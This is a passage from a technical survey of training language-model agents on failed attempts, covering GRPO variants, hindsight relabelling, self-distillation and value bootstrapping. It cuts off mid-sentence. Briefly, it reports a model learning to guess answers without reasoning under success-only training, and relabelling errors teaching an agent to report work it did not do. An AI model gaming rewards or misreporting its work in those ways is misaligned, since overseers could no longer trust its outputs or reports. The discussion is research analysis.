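That result did not fully carry over even to other models. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, as the method that learns from both successes and failures. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only successes or only failures helped, but less than training on both. On a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, training on either one alone made performance worse. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess answers without working them out when trained only on successes, and eventually produced garbled text when trained only on failures.

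Keeping the successes but giving them less weight was safer. In the same study, giving successes a tenth of the weight produced averages of 37.4, 45.3 and 60.9 percent on the three models over five benchmarks, compared with 36.3, 44.1 and 60.1 percent for DAPO. The gains were about one point per model, and Tang and colleagues tested only text problems, not agents that search or write code over many steps.

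The case for learning from failures is stronger when successes are unreliable. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with multiple-choice questions. An agent that guesses among four options gets about four of 16 attempts right, and if only one attempt is right, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +3.87 whether the agent reasoned or guessed. A program that passes a few tests may also be wrong, while one that fails a valid test is certainly wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often passing programs were wrong, using Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters. Of its programs that passed the public tests, 20.7 percent were wrong on CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, and 64.5 percent were wrong on another set, TACO.

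Their method, NOPO, therefore penalises the failures and never rewards an individual pass. On CodeContests, the starting model solved 25.0 percent of problems in one try and 51.1 percent within 512 tries. GRPO raised the single-try score to 37.2 percent but lowered the 512-try score to 48.5. NOPO raised the single-try score only to 26.9 percent but the 512-try score to 67.0. On LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, NOPO scored slightly below the starting model on a single try (25.3 percent against 26.0) but above it within 512 tries (50.9 percent against 42.3).

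GRPO is clearly better for a user who wants one working program. A high score over 512 tries helps that user only if someone can pick out the right program, and the weak tests that motivated NOPO cannot do that reliably. The high score is more valuable to a developer who plans further training, because a model that solves more problems at least occasionally will produce fewer groups in which every attempt fails. The result also complicates the earlier finding that outcome rewards mainly make a model more reliable. The starting model's score had almost levelled off by 512 tries, so more tries alone would probably not have closed a 16-point gap.

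### Sound steps inside failed attempts

All these methods penalise a failed attempt as a whole. Suppose an agent must put two cups in a cupboard. It puts the first away correctly but never finds the second. GRPO gives the same negative advantage to putting away the first cup as to searching for the second. If some successful attempts in the group contain the same steps, part of the penalty cancels, but only where the situations match closely. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for an outcome is called credit assignment.

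In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that incorrect solutions were much more useful for training when the mistakes in them were located. They trained models on mathematics problems written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Pairing whole correct solutions with whole incorrect ones brought little improvement as they added problems. They then looked for the step in each incorrect solution after which the model's own continuations tended to fail, and penalised the solution only up to and including that step. With this change, the model performed about as well as if it had trained on eight times as much correct data. This widely quoted eightfold gain required many extra continuations to locate the mistakes.

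In *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a less resource-intensive remedy to agents. Their method, SCPO, takes the longest successful attempt in a group as a reference. A separate language model, kept fixed during training, compares each step of a failed attempt with each step of the reference. A step in the failed attempt earns credit if it closely resembles a reference step later than any already matched. The attempt still counts as a failure, but its credited steps get a smaller penalty or even a reward.

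They tested SCPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on WebShop, where an agent searches a simulated online shop for a specified product. SCPO builds on GiGPO, a method that already compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model size | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 |
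| 1.5 billion | GiGPO | 86.7 | 65.0 |
| 1.5 billion | SCPO | 93.7 | 74.8 |
| 7 billion | GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| 7 billion | GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| 7 billion | SCPO | 95.3 | 77.5 |

The smaller model gained most on tasks where partial progress is common. On ALFWorld tasks involving two objects, its success rate rose from 76.4 to 90.9 percent. When the researchers let the agent earn credit repeatedly for the same reference step, that rate fell to 77.8 percent, which suggests that the benefit comes from rewarding new progress. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the GiGPO figures come from its original paper and that SCPO's results on ALFWorld with the smaller model varied by about four points between runs. Another method, HGPO, did about as well with the larger model after slightly longer training. SCPO also brought no clear improvement in mathematics or code, where a correct step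 and a subtly wrong one can look almost identical.

An agent's failed commands also provide information that the final score leaves out. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) adds a second advantage that favours attempts with fewer execution errors. With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, this raised the success rate to 41.2 percent, from 31.2 percent with outcome rewards alone, and reduced errors from 8.7 to 2.8 percent of the agent's history. Every token in an attempt still shares one advantage, so even a crude count of errors can help without locating the step that caused the failure.

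Some failures are more informative than others. A near miss shares most of its steps with a success, so comparing the two isolates the few steps that made the difference. Jung, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Agents*, trained a second agent to produce near misses, then trained the main agent to prefer expert attempts to them. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this method earned an average reward of 66.3 out of 100 across their benchmarks, compared with 59.5 for a method that used the main agent's own failures unchanged. To check whether any second agent would help, they replaced it with one that aimed to succeed, in a test on WebShop with a different model. The gain disappeared. But the method needs expert attempts and a score that gives partial credit, and a developer with a hard new task may have neither.

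### When penalties do harm

When a checker rejects correct work, the penalty makes the agent less likely to produce such work again. Unit tests rarely reject correct work if the tests are right, but language models acting as judges do so more often. When Xu, He and colleagues had Qwen3-4B check its own answers to mathematics olympiad problems, 4.2 percent of the answers it rejected were correct, and it caught only 12.5 percent of the wrong answers.

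As the agent improves, a larger share of the attempts marked as failures are actually correct. Suppose a checker catches every wrong attempt but also rejects 2 percent of the correct ones. When the agent is right half the time, about 2 percent of the rejected attempts are correct. When it is right 95 percent of the time, about 28 percent are. GRPO compounds the error by penalizing failures most heavily when they are rare, which is also when their labels are least reliable. A lone rejected attempt in a group of 16 gets a weight of −3.87.

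Even accurate penalties can ruin a model if they are too strong. Le Roux and colleagues showed this for reused old attempts, and the garbled text in Tang and colleagues' experiment shows that it can happen with recent ones too. Repeated penalties move probability away from the likely tokens, and some of it ends up on irrelevant ones. Developers also usually generate attempts with one program and train on them with another, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widened this gap and that heavier penalties widened it further, which can make training collapse. Their method doubles the penalty on a failed attempt's most probable tokens at first, to encourage variety, and then reduces it to the normal level as training proceeds.

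NOPO limits the penalty on failed attempts in two ways. The penalty fades once the model is less likely to produce the attempt than the starting model was. NOPO also multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts in the group that passed the tests, so it is zero when none passed. This second safeguard discards every failure on the agent's hardest problems, yet it gave better results than penalising all failures equally, both on the training benchmark and on others.

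SCPO likewise changes nothing when a group contains no success, because it has no reference attempt. With only a pass-or-fail score, even the methods that handle failures most carefully teach the agent nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. To use those attempts, a developer has to get information from them beyond that score, for example by treating an attempt as a success at a different goal it happened to reach, or by having the agent write down what went wrong.

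## Learning from events that carry no reward

Attempts that all fail still contain plenty of information besides their scores, such as which button opened which page and which command produced which error. An experiment on rats almost a century ago showed that an animal can learn from events like these without reward, and it suggests an exact definition of such learning.

### Rats in a maze

Macmillan's *Latent Learning* takes its data from a 1930 paper by the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, in which three groups of hungry rats ran the same maze day after day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onward. Swinging doors and curtains hid each junction until the rat had committed itself, so it could not find the way by looking ahead.

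UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* gives approximate figures for the rats' wrong turns. All the rats made about 30 on their first run. On day 11, the always-fed rats made about 8, and the late-fed and never-fed rats made about 16. The late-fed rats then got their first meal. On day 12 they made about 5 wrong turns, about the same as the always-fed rats, while the never-fed rats still made about 16.

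The always-fed rats had needed five meals just to get down to 16 wrong turns, so the late-fed rats can't have learned the route from a single meal. They must have learned most of it while wandering, and the food gave them a reason to use it. Tolman called this latent learning, and he referred to what the rats had acquired as a cognitive map.

One doubt about the experiment is that the unfed rats also improved, from 30 wrong turns to 16, so perhaps they found something other than food rewarding, such as getting out of the maze. With a machine the doubt doesn't arise, because the reward is a number that the developer sets. Let $e$ be a stretch of experience in which the agent earned no reward, $U(\theta, e)$ the parameters after training on it, and $J_g(\theta)$ the agent's success rate when it aims at goal $g$. The agent has learned without reward if

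$$J_g\big(U(\theta, e)\big) > J_g(\theta) \quad \text{for some goal } g$$

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, $U(\theta, e) = \theta$, so the two sides are equal and the agent has learned nothing. Under the definition, a training method may compute its own scores from $e$ afterwards, provided the agent earned none at the time. The agent also needs to improve only at *some* goal, which may not be the one the developer cares about.

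### Relabelling a failure as a success

Suppose a hockey player shoots and the puck passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it would have been perfect if the net had been further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to train agents that take their goal as an input. After an attempt at goal A, the method stores every step with its original rewards, which are all bad if the attempt failed. It then stores the same steps again with A replaced by B, the goal that the final state satisfies, and recalculates the rewards. The agent trains on both copies, and in the second the attempt is a success.

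The second copy is accurate because a goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use attempts made in pursuit of a different goal, and a way to tell which goal a given state satisfies.

Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the method with a string of bits, in which each action flips one bit and the agent must match a random target. In a four-bit version, an agent that starts at 0000 and aims for 1111 might flip the first and third bits and stop at 1010. Relabelling treats this failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach 1010. From enough such examples, the agent learns to flip the bits that differ from the target, a general rule that also works for 1111. Without relabelling, a standard algorithm could solve the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 possible strings. With relabelling, it solved the task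 up to 50 bits, or more than $10^{15}$ strings, nearly all of which the agent could not have seen.

Relabelling also let researchers train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects with only a success-or-failure reward, and what it learned then worked on a real arm. Picking up was the hardest task to start learning. At first the researchers had to begin half the attempts with the box already in the gripper, because an arm that never lifts the box never produces an attempt that ends with the box in the air. They later found this unnecessary if some of the goals were on the table.

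For a robot arm, a program can read off the goal that an attempt reached, because the goal is the position of the box. A language agent's goal is a sentence, so relabeling an attempt requires a new sentence that the attempt satisfies. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models to write it. Suppose a user wants a supplier below a certain price, and the agent searches seven suppliers, but the best offer it finds is slightly above the limit. The attempt fails this request, but it is a sound answer to a request to compare the seven suppliers.

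AgentHER first sorts failed attempts by type and discards those with serious flaws, such as invented observations. It then lists what each remaining attempt achieved. One language model writes a request that those achievements would satisfy, and a different model checks whether the attempt satisfies it. The new request and the old attempt together become a training example.

Ding tested this on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and ToolBench, which tests whether an agent can call the right online services. For WebArena, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 612 tasks, and Ding kept another 200 for testing. Relabelling the 3,000 failures cost \$2.98 and produced 2,144 examples, which Ding added to 500 successes. The table gives success rates in percent.

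| Model trained | WebArena, successes only | WebArena, AgentHER | ToolBench, successes only | ToolBench, AgentHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 29.9 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.9 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.8 | 26.5 | 61.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4 | 24.8 | 58.3 | 69.0 |

The gains over success-only training, between 7.6 and 11.4 points, are large for three dollars of relabelling. But accurate relabels account for only part of the gain. When Ding paired the failed attempts with random requests, the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 20.4 percent on WebArena, 2.6 points above success-only training, or about three tenths of the full gain. The gains also came from training on another model's failures. Two further rounds of training on its own failures raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 26.5 to 28.2 percent. As the model improved, the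 pipeline accepted fewer of its failures.

Some failures contain much more to relabel than others. In a version with a single checking model, attempts that stopped early added 11.0 points on WebArena, attempts that broke one of the user's conditions added 9.6, and attempts that ended in a tool error added 2.0. Tool errors contribute less because an agent whose tool crashes at the start hasn't reached any other goal worth learning.

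### Predicting what happens next

Relabelling needs an attempt that got somewhere. Prediction can use any single step, including a mistake, because every action has some consequence. The rats' cognitive map was knowledge of this sort, about where each turn leads.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents two training methods in which an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Both begin with expert demonstrations, which pair each situation with the expert's action. An agent that only imitates these never sees what other actions would have led to. So in each situation the researchers had the agent propose several alternative actions, carried each one out and recorded the result without scoring it. On a flight-booking site, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

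Their first method, implicit world modelling, trains the agent to predict the next state $s'$, which is simply text, from the situation $s$ and the action $a$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(s,\,a,\,s')} \log p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$$

The agent first learns to predict what the environment returned, using ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers then train the same parameters to imitate the expert. The agent doesn't run a simulation when it later works on a task. The researchers hope that learning to predict an error message will also make the agent less likely to cause it.

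The other method, self-reflection, uses the recorded results to explain the expert's choice. Suppose that in an online shop, the expert clicks on a blue shirt for \$15 and the agent's alternative is a red one for \$30. The model is given both results and writes an explanation, such as that the red shirt exceeds the user's \$20 budget. It is then trained to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action. An agent that has learned to check the budget can also do so when buying other products.

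Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared both methods with plain imitation in eight environments, using three models and the same number of training steps for each method. Both methods beat imitation in every case. The results for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, are typical. The figures are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one.

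| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (questions with web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
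| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Self-reflection helped most with planning under several conditions at once, as in TravelPlanner. World modelling did well where the environment reacts predictably, as in WebShop. World modelling also improved steadily as the researchers recorded more alternative actions for each situation, whereas self-reflection worked best with two to four. With many alternatives, some are as good as the expert's action, so the contrast with it is less clear.

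World modelling also helped on household tasks unlike those in training, raising the same model's success rate from 63.3 to 78.1 percent. When the researchers added reinforcement learning with GRPO in three of the environments, agents that had first learned from consequences still finished ahead of agents that had only imitated, and GRPO applied directly to the original model did worst. Learning from consequences can therefore prepare an agent for training on outcome rewards.

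The expert's demonstrations are successes, even if they aren't the agent's own, so these experiments don't show that an agent can learn without any successes. The agent did need fewer demonstrations. On WebShop, either method with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation with all of them.

A robotics experiment did without demonstrations as well as rewards. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a lid resting on a box, and told it to aim for that in every attempt. The agent learns to predict which states follow from which actions. One network turns a situation and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and another does the same for a possible later state, $\psi(s_f)$. Training makes their product high if $s_f$ really did come later in the same attempt, and low if it came from a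 different one. The product then estimates

$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f) = \log \frac{Q(s,a,s_f)}{\rho(s_f)}$$

where $Q$ is how likely the agent is to reach $s_f$ after this action, with sooner counting for more, and $\rho$ is how often it reaches $s_f$ in general. The agent learns to choose actions that make this number high for its goal.

Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each of the three arm tasks. The trained agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts at putting the lid on the box, 9,329 at moving a block between bins and 15,895 at inserting a peg. Long before its first success, it had learned to move the arm, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. Liu and colleagues had expected the method to fail, because estimates for a goal the agent has never reached should be meaningless, and they say they lack a clear theory of why it works. But the result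 meets the definition of learning without reward about as clearly as any experiment could. It comes from small simulated worlds where one picture can specify the goal, which would be harder for a task such as repairing a program.

### Writing down what went wrong

A language model can also learn from a failure by reading about it. In Experiential Reinforcement Learning, by Shi and colleagues, the agent reflects on a poor first attempt and tries again. The reflection earns the same reward as the second attempt, so training makes useful reflections more likely. Training also teaches the model to reproduce successful second attempts, so the finished agent behaves as if it had already made the mistake and reflected on it.

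The researchers tested this on two grid puzzles and a set of questions that require searching several documents. In FrozenLake the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole, and in Sokoban it must push boxes onto marked squares. They withheld the rules of both puzzles, so the agent had to infer them. The baseline was GRPO with ten attempts per task, while the new method used five first attempts and five second attempts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

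| Model and task | GRPO | Full method | Retry without a written reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA (questions) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Olmo-3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Olmo-3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olmo-3-7B, HotpotQA (questions) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The headline gains of up to 81 percent on multi-step puzzles and 11 percent on questions come from the first and third rows, and are in percentage points. The 81-point gain is exceptional; the other model gained 16 points on the same puzzle.

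The last column shows results when the agent saw the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to improve, but wrote no diagnosis. For Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, this simpler retry produced 53 of the 81 points gained, so most of the gain came from trying again with the first attempt in view. On FrozenLake, the simpler retry did much worse than plain GRPO, so the gain there depended on the written reflection.

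Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback without a second attempt. Their method, SDPO, has the model reread its own attempt with the feedback in front of it. In one of their examples the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that it should leave out $n$. Rereading with this in mind, the model finds the part of the code that includes $n$ improbable and the rest still fine. SDPO uses the change in probability as the advantage of each possible next token $v$:

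$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the task, $f$ the feedback and $y_{<t}$ the attempt up to that point. If the feedback lowers a token's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, that token's advantage is about −2.1, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives about +2.1. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same penalty. Rereading the attempt is also much faster than writing a new one.

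On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached 41.2 percent in a quarter as many attempts. It still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its advantages into one number per attempt, which kept it from singling out a mistake, so part of the gain came from the extra information.

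SDPO depends on how well the model can use feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training can also become unstable because the model learns from its own reassessments of its attempts. Training eventually diverged when the version that reread the attempts always had the latest parameters. Using a copy that changes slowly prevented this.

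### When nothing has succeeded

SDPO re-evaluates a failed attempt using feedback from the environment and, if the group contains one, a successful attempt at the same problem. On hard problems there are no successful attempts, so only the feedback is available. Hübotter and colleagues tested the two sources separately and together. The model began at 27.9 percent and reached 39.9 percent with only the environment's feedback, 42.6 percent with only its own successful solutions, and 48.3 percent with both.

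Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* that SDPO breaks down in this situation. They allowed the model one attempt at a time, so it never had another, successful attempt at the same problem to learn from. On FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms, SDPO scored 40.9 percent, barely above the untrained model's 39.3. The clearest failure was on Manufactoria, where the model must write a program in an unfamiliar language to check whether a string of coloured symbols contains a given pattern. The starting model solved 0.38 percent of these problems and SDPO raised this to only 0.95 percent, even though the model received detailed feedback for every way a program could fail.

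The method is designed to learn from groups of attempts, so allowing it only one attempt at a time is a harsh test. But groups would have helped little at first, because at a pass rate of 0.38 percent, only about 3 percent of groups of eight contain a success.

The paper's own method, RESD, keeps SDPO's rereading but changes what the model reads. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on its cause and adds general lessons to a "playbook" that persists through training. It also saves any successful solution for later use. With this material, the same model solved 35.8 percent of the Manufactoria problems. The failures therefore contained enough information for SDPO, but the model needed an extra step to use it. An error report shows that a program rejected the wrong string, and the model had to work out which decision in the program was responsible.

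Hübotter and colleagues report contrary evidence. They took nine programming questions on which the starting model had less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts, and ran SDPO on each question separately, updating the model after every batch of failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2 percent of runs, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6 percent for keeping past feedback in the prompt. One question was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts with no earlier success. Outcome-reward training could have done no better than repeated sampling, because it doesn't change the model until the first success.

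The sample was only nine questions, and the researchers excluded any that none of the methods had solved. Still, the result shows that SDPO can learn from raw feedback before any success. The two findings are compatible if what matters most is whether the model can interpret the feedback. A model that has read a lot of Python knows what a division by zero usually means, but it can learn little from an error report in Manufactoria's private language until it has worked out the rules. The experiments also differ in how long SDPO kept trying. It had up to 2,750 attempts at a single Python question, but at most four rounds of updates on each Manufactoria problem. SDPO still learned something in Manufactoria, where the share of individual tests its programs passed rose from 25 to 38 percent. With RESD, that share reached 77 percent.

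Experiential Reinforcement Learning is still exposed to the zero-reward barrier. If every second attempt scores 0, the reflections also score 0, every advantage is zero, and the method has no successful second attempt to imitate. It helps by making the first success come sooner. If reflection raises the pass rate of second attempts from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the first success takes 50 second attempts on average instead of 1,000.

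Of these mechanisms, prediction depends least on success. A failed command teaches the agent what the command does, whatever the task was, and the robot arm experiment shows that an agent can reach its first success this way. Relabelling also works without success at the original goal, as long as the attempts reach something, and the bit-string experiment shows how far that can generalise. Neither AgentHER nor Early Experience shows that these mechanisms work for language agents without any successes to start from, because AgentHER's training data included 500 successes and Early Experience began with an expert.

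Outcome rewards can become the better training signal again once successes are common. Early in training, RESD improved faster than GRPO while making one attempt per problem, compared with GRPO's eight. On a task that involved simulating bouncing objects, RESD later became unstable and its performance fell relative to GRPO's. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest starting with RESD and switching to GRPO when groups of attempts regularly contain successes.

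### When the lesson is wrong

An outcome reward from a sound test is accurate, but a model writes the relabels and reflections and can get them wrong. Training on a false one teaches the agent something false. A bad relabel pairs an attempt with a request that the attempt doesn't fulfill. For example, if the agent looked at six suppliers and the new request mentions seven, the agent learns to report work it hasn't done.

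Ding had people check the relabels, and they found 94.1 percent of the WebArena examples valid when one model approved them and 97.1 percent when two different models had to agree. With no confidence threshold, 15 percent were invalid, and the trained model's success rate fell from 26.5 to 22.3 percent. Training only on successes gave 17.8 percent, so invalid relabels seem to reduce the benefit before they do outright harm. Strict checking also discards valid relabels, which made up 38.7 percent of those the filter rejected.

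Training a model on its own explanations can do more damage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a model on explanations it had written for the expert's actions without observing the outcomes of any alternatives. Success on WebShop fell to 25.0 percent, from 47.3 percent with plain imitation. When the model wrote its explanations after observing those outcomes, success rose to 58.2 percent. A model can always produce a plausible reason for an action, and observed outcomes keep that reason tied to the facts.

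Stored lessons can spread an error from one task to others. Removing Shi and colleagues' store of earlier successful reflections raised Olmo-3-7B's score on Sokoban from 0.20 to 0.24. The difference is small, but the researchers suspect that the weak model had kept reusing its inaccurate early reflections.

Even a correct lesson can be too broad. Zhang, Li and colleagues followed a model through four updates on one Manufactoria problem, which required a program that accepts any string containing the pattern BRBR. The first program referred to a state that didn't exist and passed no tests. The second passed 84 percent but rejected strings that began with a symbol outside the pattern, so the model recorded the lesson that a program should skip such symbols. The third program followed that lesson and passed 96 percent, but it kept skipping after the string had run out and looped forever. The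 model then limited the rule to strings with symbols left in them, and the fourth program passed every test.

To remove bad lessons, RESD has the model mark every entry in the playbook as helpful, harmful or neutral after each failure, then deletes entries with at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones. But the same model wrote the lessons it is marking. In the BRBR problem, it was the next run of the tests that exposed the faulty rule.

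## Bootstrapping from one's own estimates and outputs

A model that writes reflections on its failures and then trains on them is relying on its own output. Researchers call learning of this sort bootstrapping, and they use the word for two different things. In value bootstrapping, an agent updates an estimate of future reward from a later estimate instead of waiting for the final outcome. In self-training, a model trains on data that it generated and selected itself. (Statisticians also have a resampling method called the bootstrap, which has nothing to do with either.)

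### Learning an estimate from the next estimate

Let $V(s)$ be an agent's estimate of the reward it will eventually earn from situation $s$. The obvious way to improve the estimate is to finish the attempt and compare the estimate with what happened. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, analysed an alternative, which is to compare each estimate with the one that follows it. If a step earns reward $r$ and leads to situation $s'$, the update is

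$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the amount by which one more step of experience changed the forecast. Suppose a coding agent estimates its chance of fixing a bug at 0.3, then reproduces the bug and raises the estimate to 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discount, the estimate for the earlier situation rises to 0.33 immediately, perhaps hours before any test runs.

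Arthur Samuel's checkers program had used such a method decades earlier, but Sutton described these methods as poorly understood. He proved that, in special cases, they converge to the right predictions.

The same idea can make a failed attempt useful. Imagine a small world with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, in which an agent has made two attempts. In attempt 1 it went from A to B and then into a dead end. In attempt 2 it started at C, went to B, and from there reached the goal. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each move $a$ in each situation $s$, and assumes that the agent will follow the move with the best one it knows. With a full-sized step, its update is

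$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Let the discount be 0.9. Attempt 2 sets the value of moving from B to the goal at 1, and attempt 1 sets the value of moving from B to the dead end at 0. The agent then goes back over its record of attempt 1. The move from A to B earned nothing, but it leads to B, so its value becomes

$$0 + 0.9 \times \max(1, 0) = 0.9$$

The agent has learned that going from A to B is a good move, even though no attempt from A succeeded. It learned from the failed attempt that A leads to B, and from the successful one that B can lead to the goal.

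Success-only training would copy attempt 2 and teach the agent nothing about A. A policy gradient whose baseline is the average return of the two attempts would do worse, because it would give the move from A to B an advantage of −0.5 and make it less likely. Sutton's update for $V$, which has no maximum in it, gives an intermediate result. Half of the agent's visits to B ended at the goal, so the value of B settles at 0.5 and that of A at 0.45.

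Value bootstrapping needs at least one success. If every reward is 0 and every estimate starts at 0, every TD error is 0 and the agent learns nothing. This is the zero-reward barrier again, but it is lower here because the success can come from a different starting point. The agent must also recognise B when it reaches it again. For a language model, the situation is all the text so far, so B reached from A and B reached from C are different texts. What the model learns about B from one starting point transfers to the other only if the network treats the two texts as similar.

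### How errors build up over long tasks

In the small world, the estimate for B was exact. In practice, a neural network supplies the estimates, each is slightly wrong, and each serves as the target for the one before it, so errors accumulate. If every update adds 0.01 too much and the discount is 0.99, a situation 100 steps from a reward of 1 has a true value of $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37, and an accumulated error of about 0.63. Q-learning is likely to overestimate because it uses the highest estimate among the possible moves. If two moves are both worth 0.5 and the network estimates them at 0.4 and 0.6, Q-learning uses the 0.6.

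Bootstrapping is also slow, because each update carries information back by only one step. *GTRL* (2026) points out that information about a goal $T$ steps away therefore takes on the order of $T$ updates to arrive.

In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), Seohong Park argues that these accumulating errors are the main reason Q-learning has not scaled to long tasks, and doubts that current versions can handle tasks with more than about 100 meaningful decisions. As anecdotal evidence, Park notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning did not use one-step Q-learning, including AlphaGo at Go, OpenAI Five at the video game Dota 2, and the training of language models. Pretraining avoids the accumulating errors because its target is the actual next word in an existing text.

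The experiments behind the essay are in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). One compared two versions of Q-learning on a simulated combination lock with a sequence of up to 4,096 positions. Each position has one correct action out of two, and a wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. One version was ordinary Q-learning, and the other adds up 64 actual rewards before using an estimate for the rest. Ordinary Q-learning's performance declined faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end of the lock. Larger networks and slower learning barely helped.

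They also tested four standard methods on four hard simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. No method solved all four tasks. Only two of the methods bootstrap, so this result alone does not show that bootstrapping caused the failures. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers changed one of the bootstrapping methods to count several actual rewards before using an estimate. With the same network and training objective, the changed method did substantially better on many of the tasks.

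Another remedy is to build long estimates out of fewer pieces. If an agent knows how far it is from $s$ to some midpoint $w$, and from $w$ to the goal $g$, it can combine the two:

$$V(s,g) \geq V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

The two sides are equal when $w$ lies on a shortest route. By joining halves, an agent can cover 4,000 steps in about 12 rounds instead of 4,000 rounds. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three of the long tasks. The figures are success rates in percent.

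| Task | One-step TD | Actual outcomes only | Joining two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot in a giant maze | 3 | 79 | 79 |
| Robot arm, 4×5 button puzzle | 19 | 47 | 97 |
| Robot arm, 4×6 button puzzle | 13 | 37 | 51 |

In the maze, an agent that learned only from how long recorded journeys took, without using its own estimates, did as well as the new method. Bootstrapping helped in the puzzles, where the agent had to combine parts of different recordings, but only when the chain of estimates was short. The new method assumes that the world is predictable and that the task is to reach a given state. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the one-step update but penalises estimates that contradict others many steps away, and reports consistent gains over both one-step and multi-step updates on simulated robots.

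### Learned values in language-model training

When developers first applied PPO to language models, they trained a second network, the critic, to estimate $V$. Most dropped the critic after DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, which instead uses the average reward of a group of responses. One reason was the memory the critic required. It is typically a full-sized language model and doubles the memory that training needs, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Some developers have since returned to using critics, mostly in a form that bootstraps very little.

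PPO mixes estimates with actual outcomes in a proportion set by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $\delta_t$ is the TD error at token $t$, the advantage of that token is

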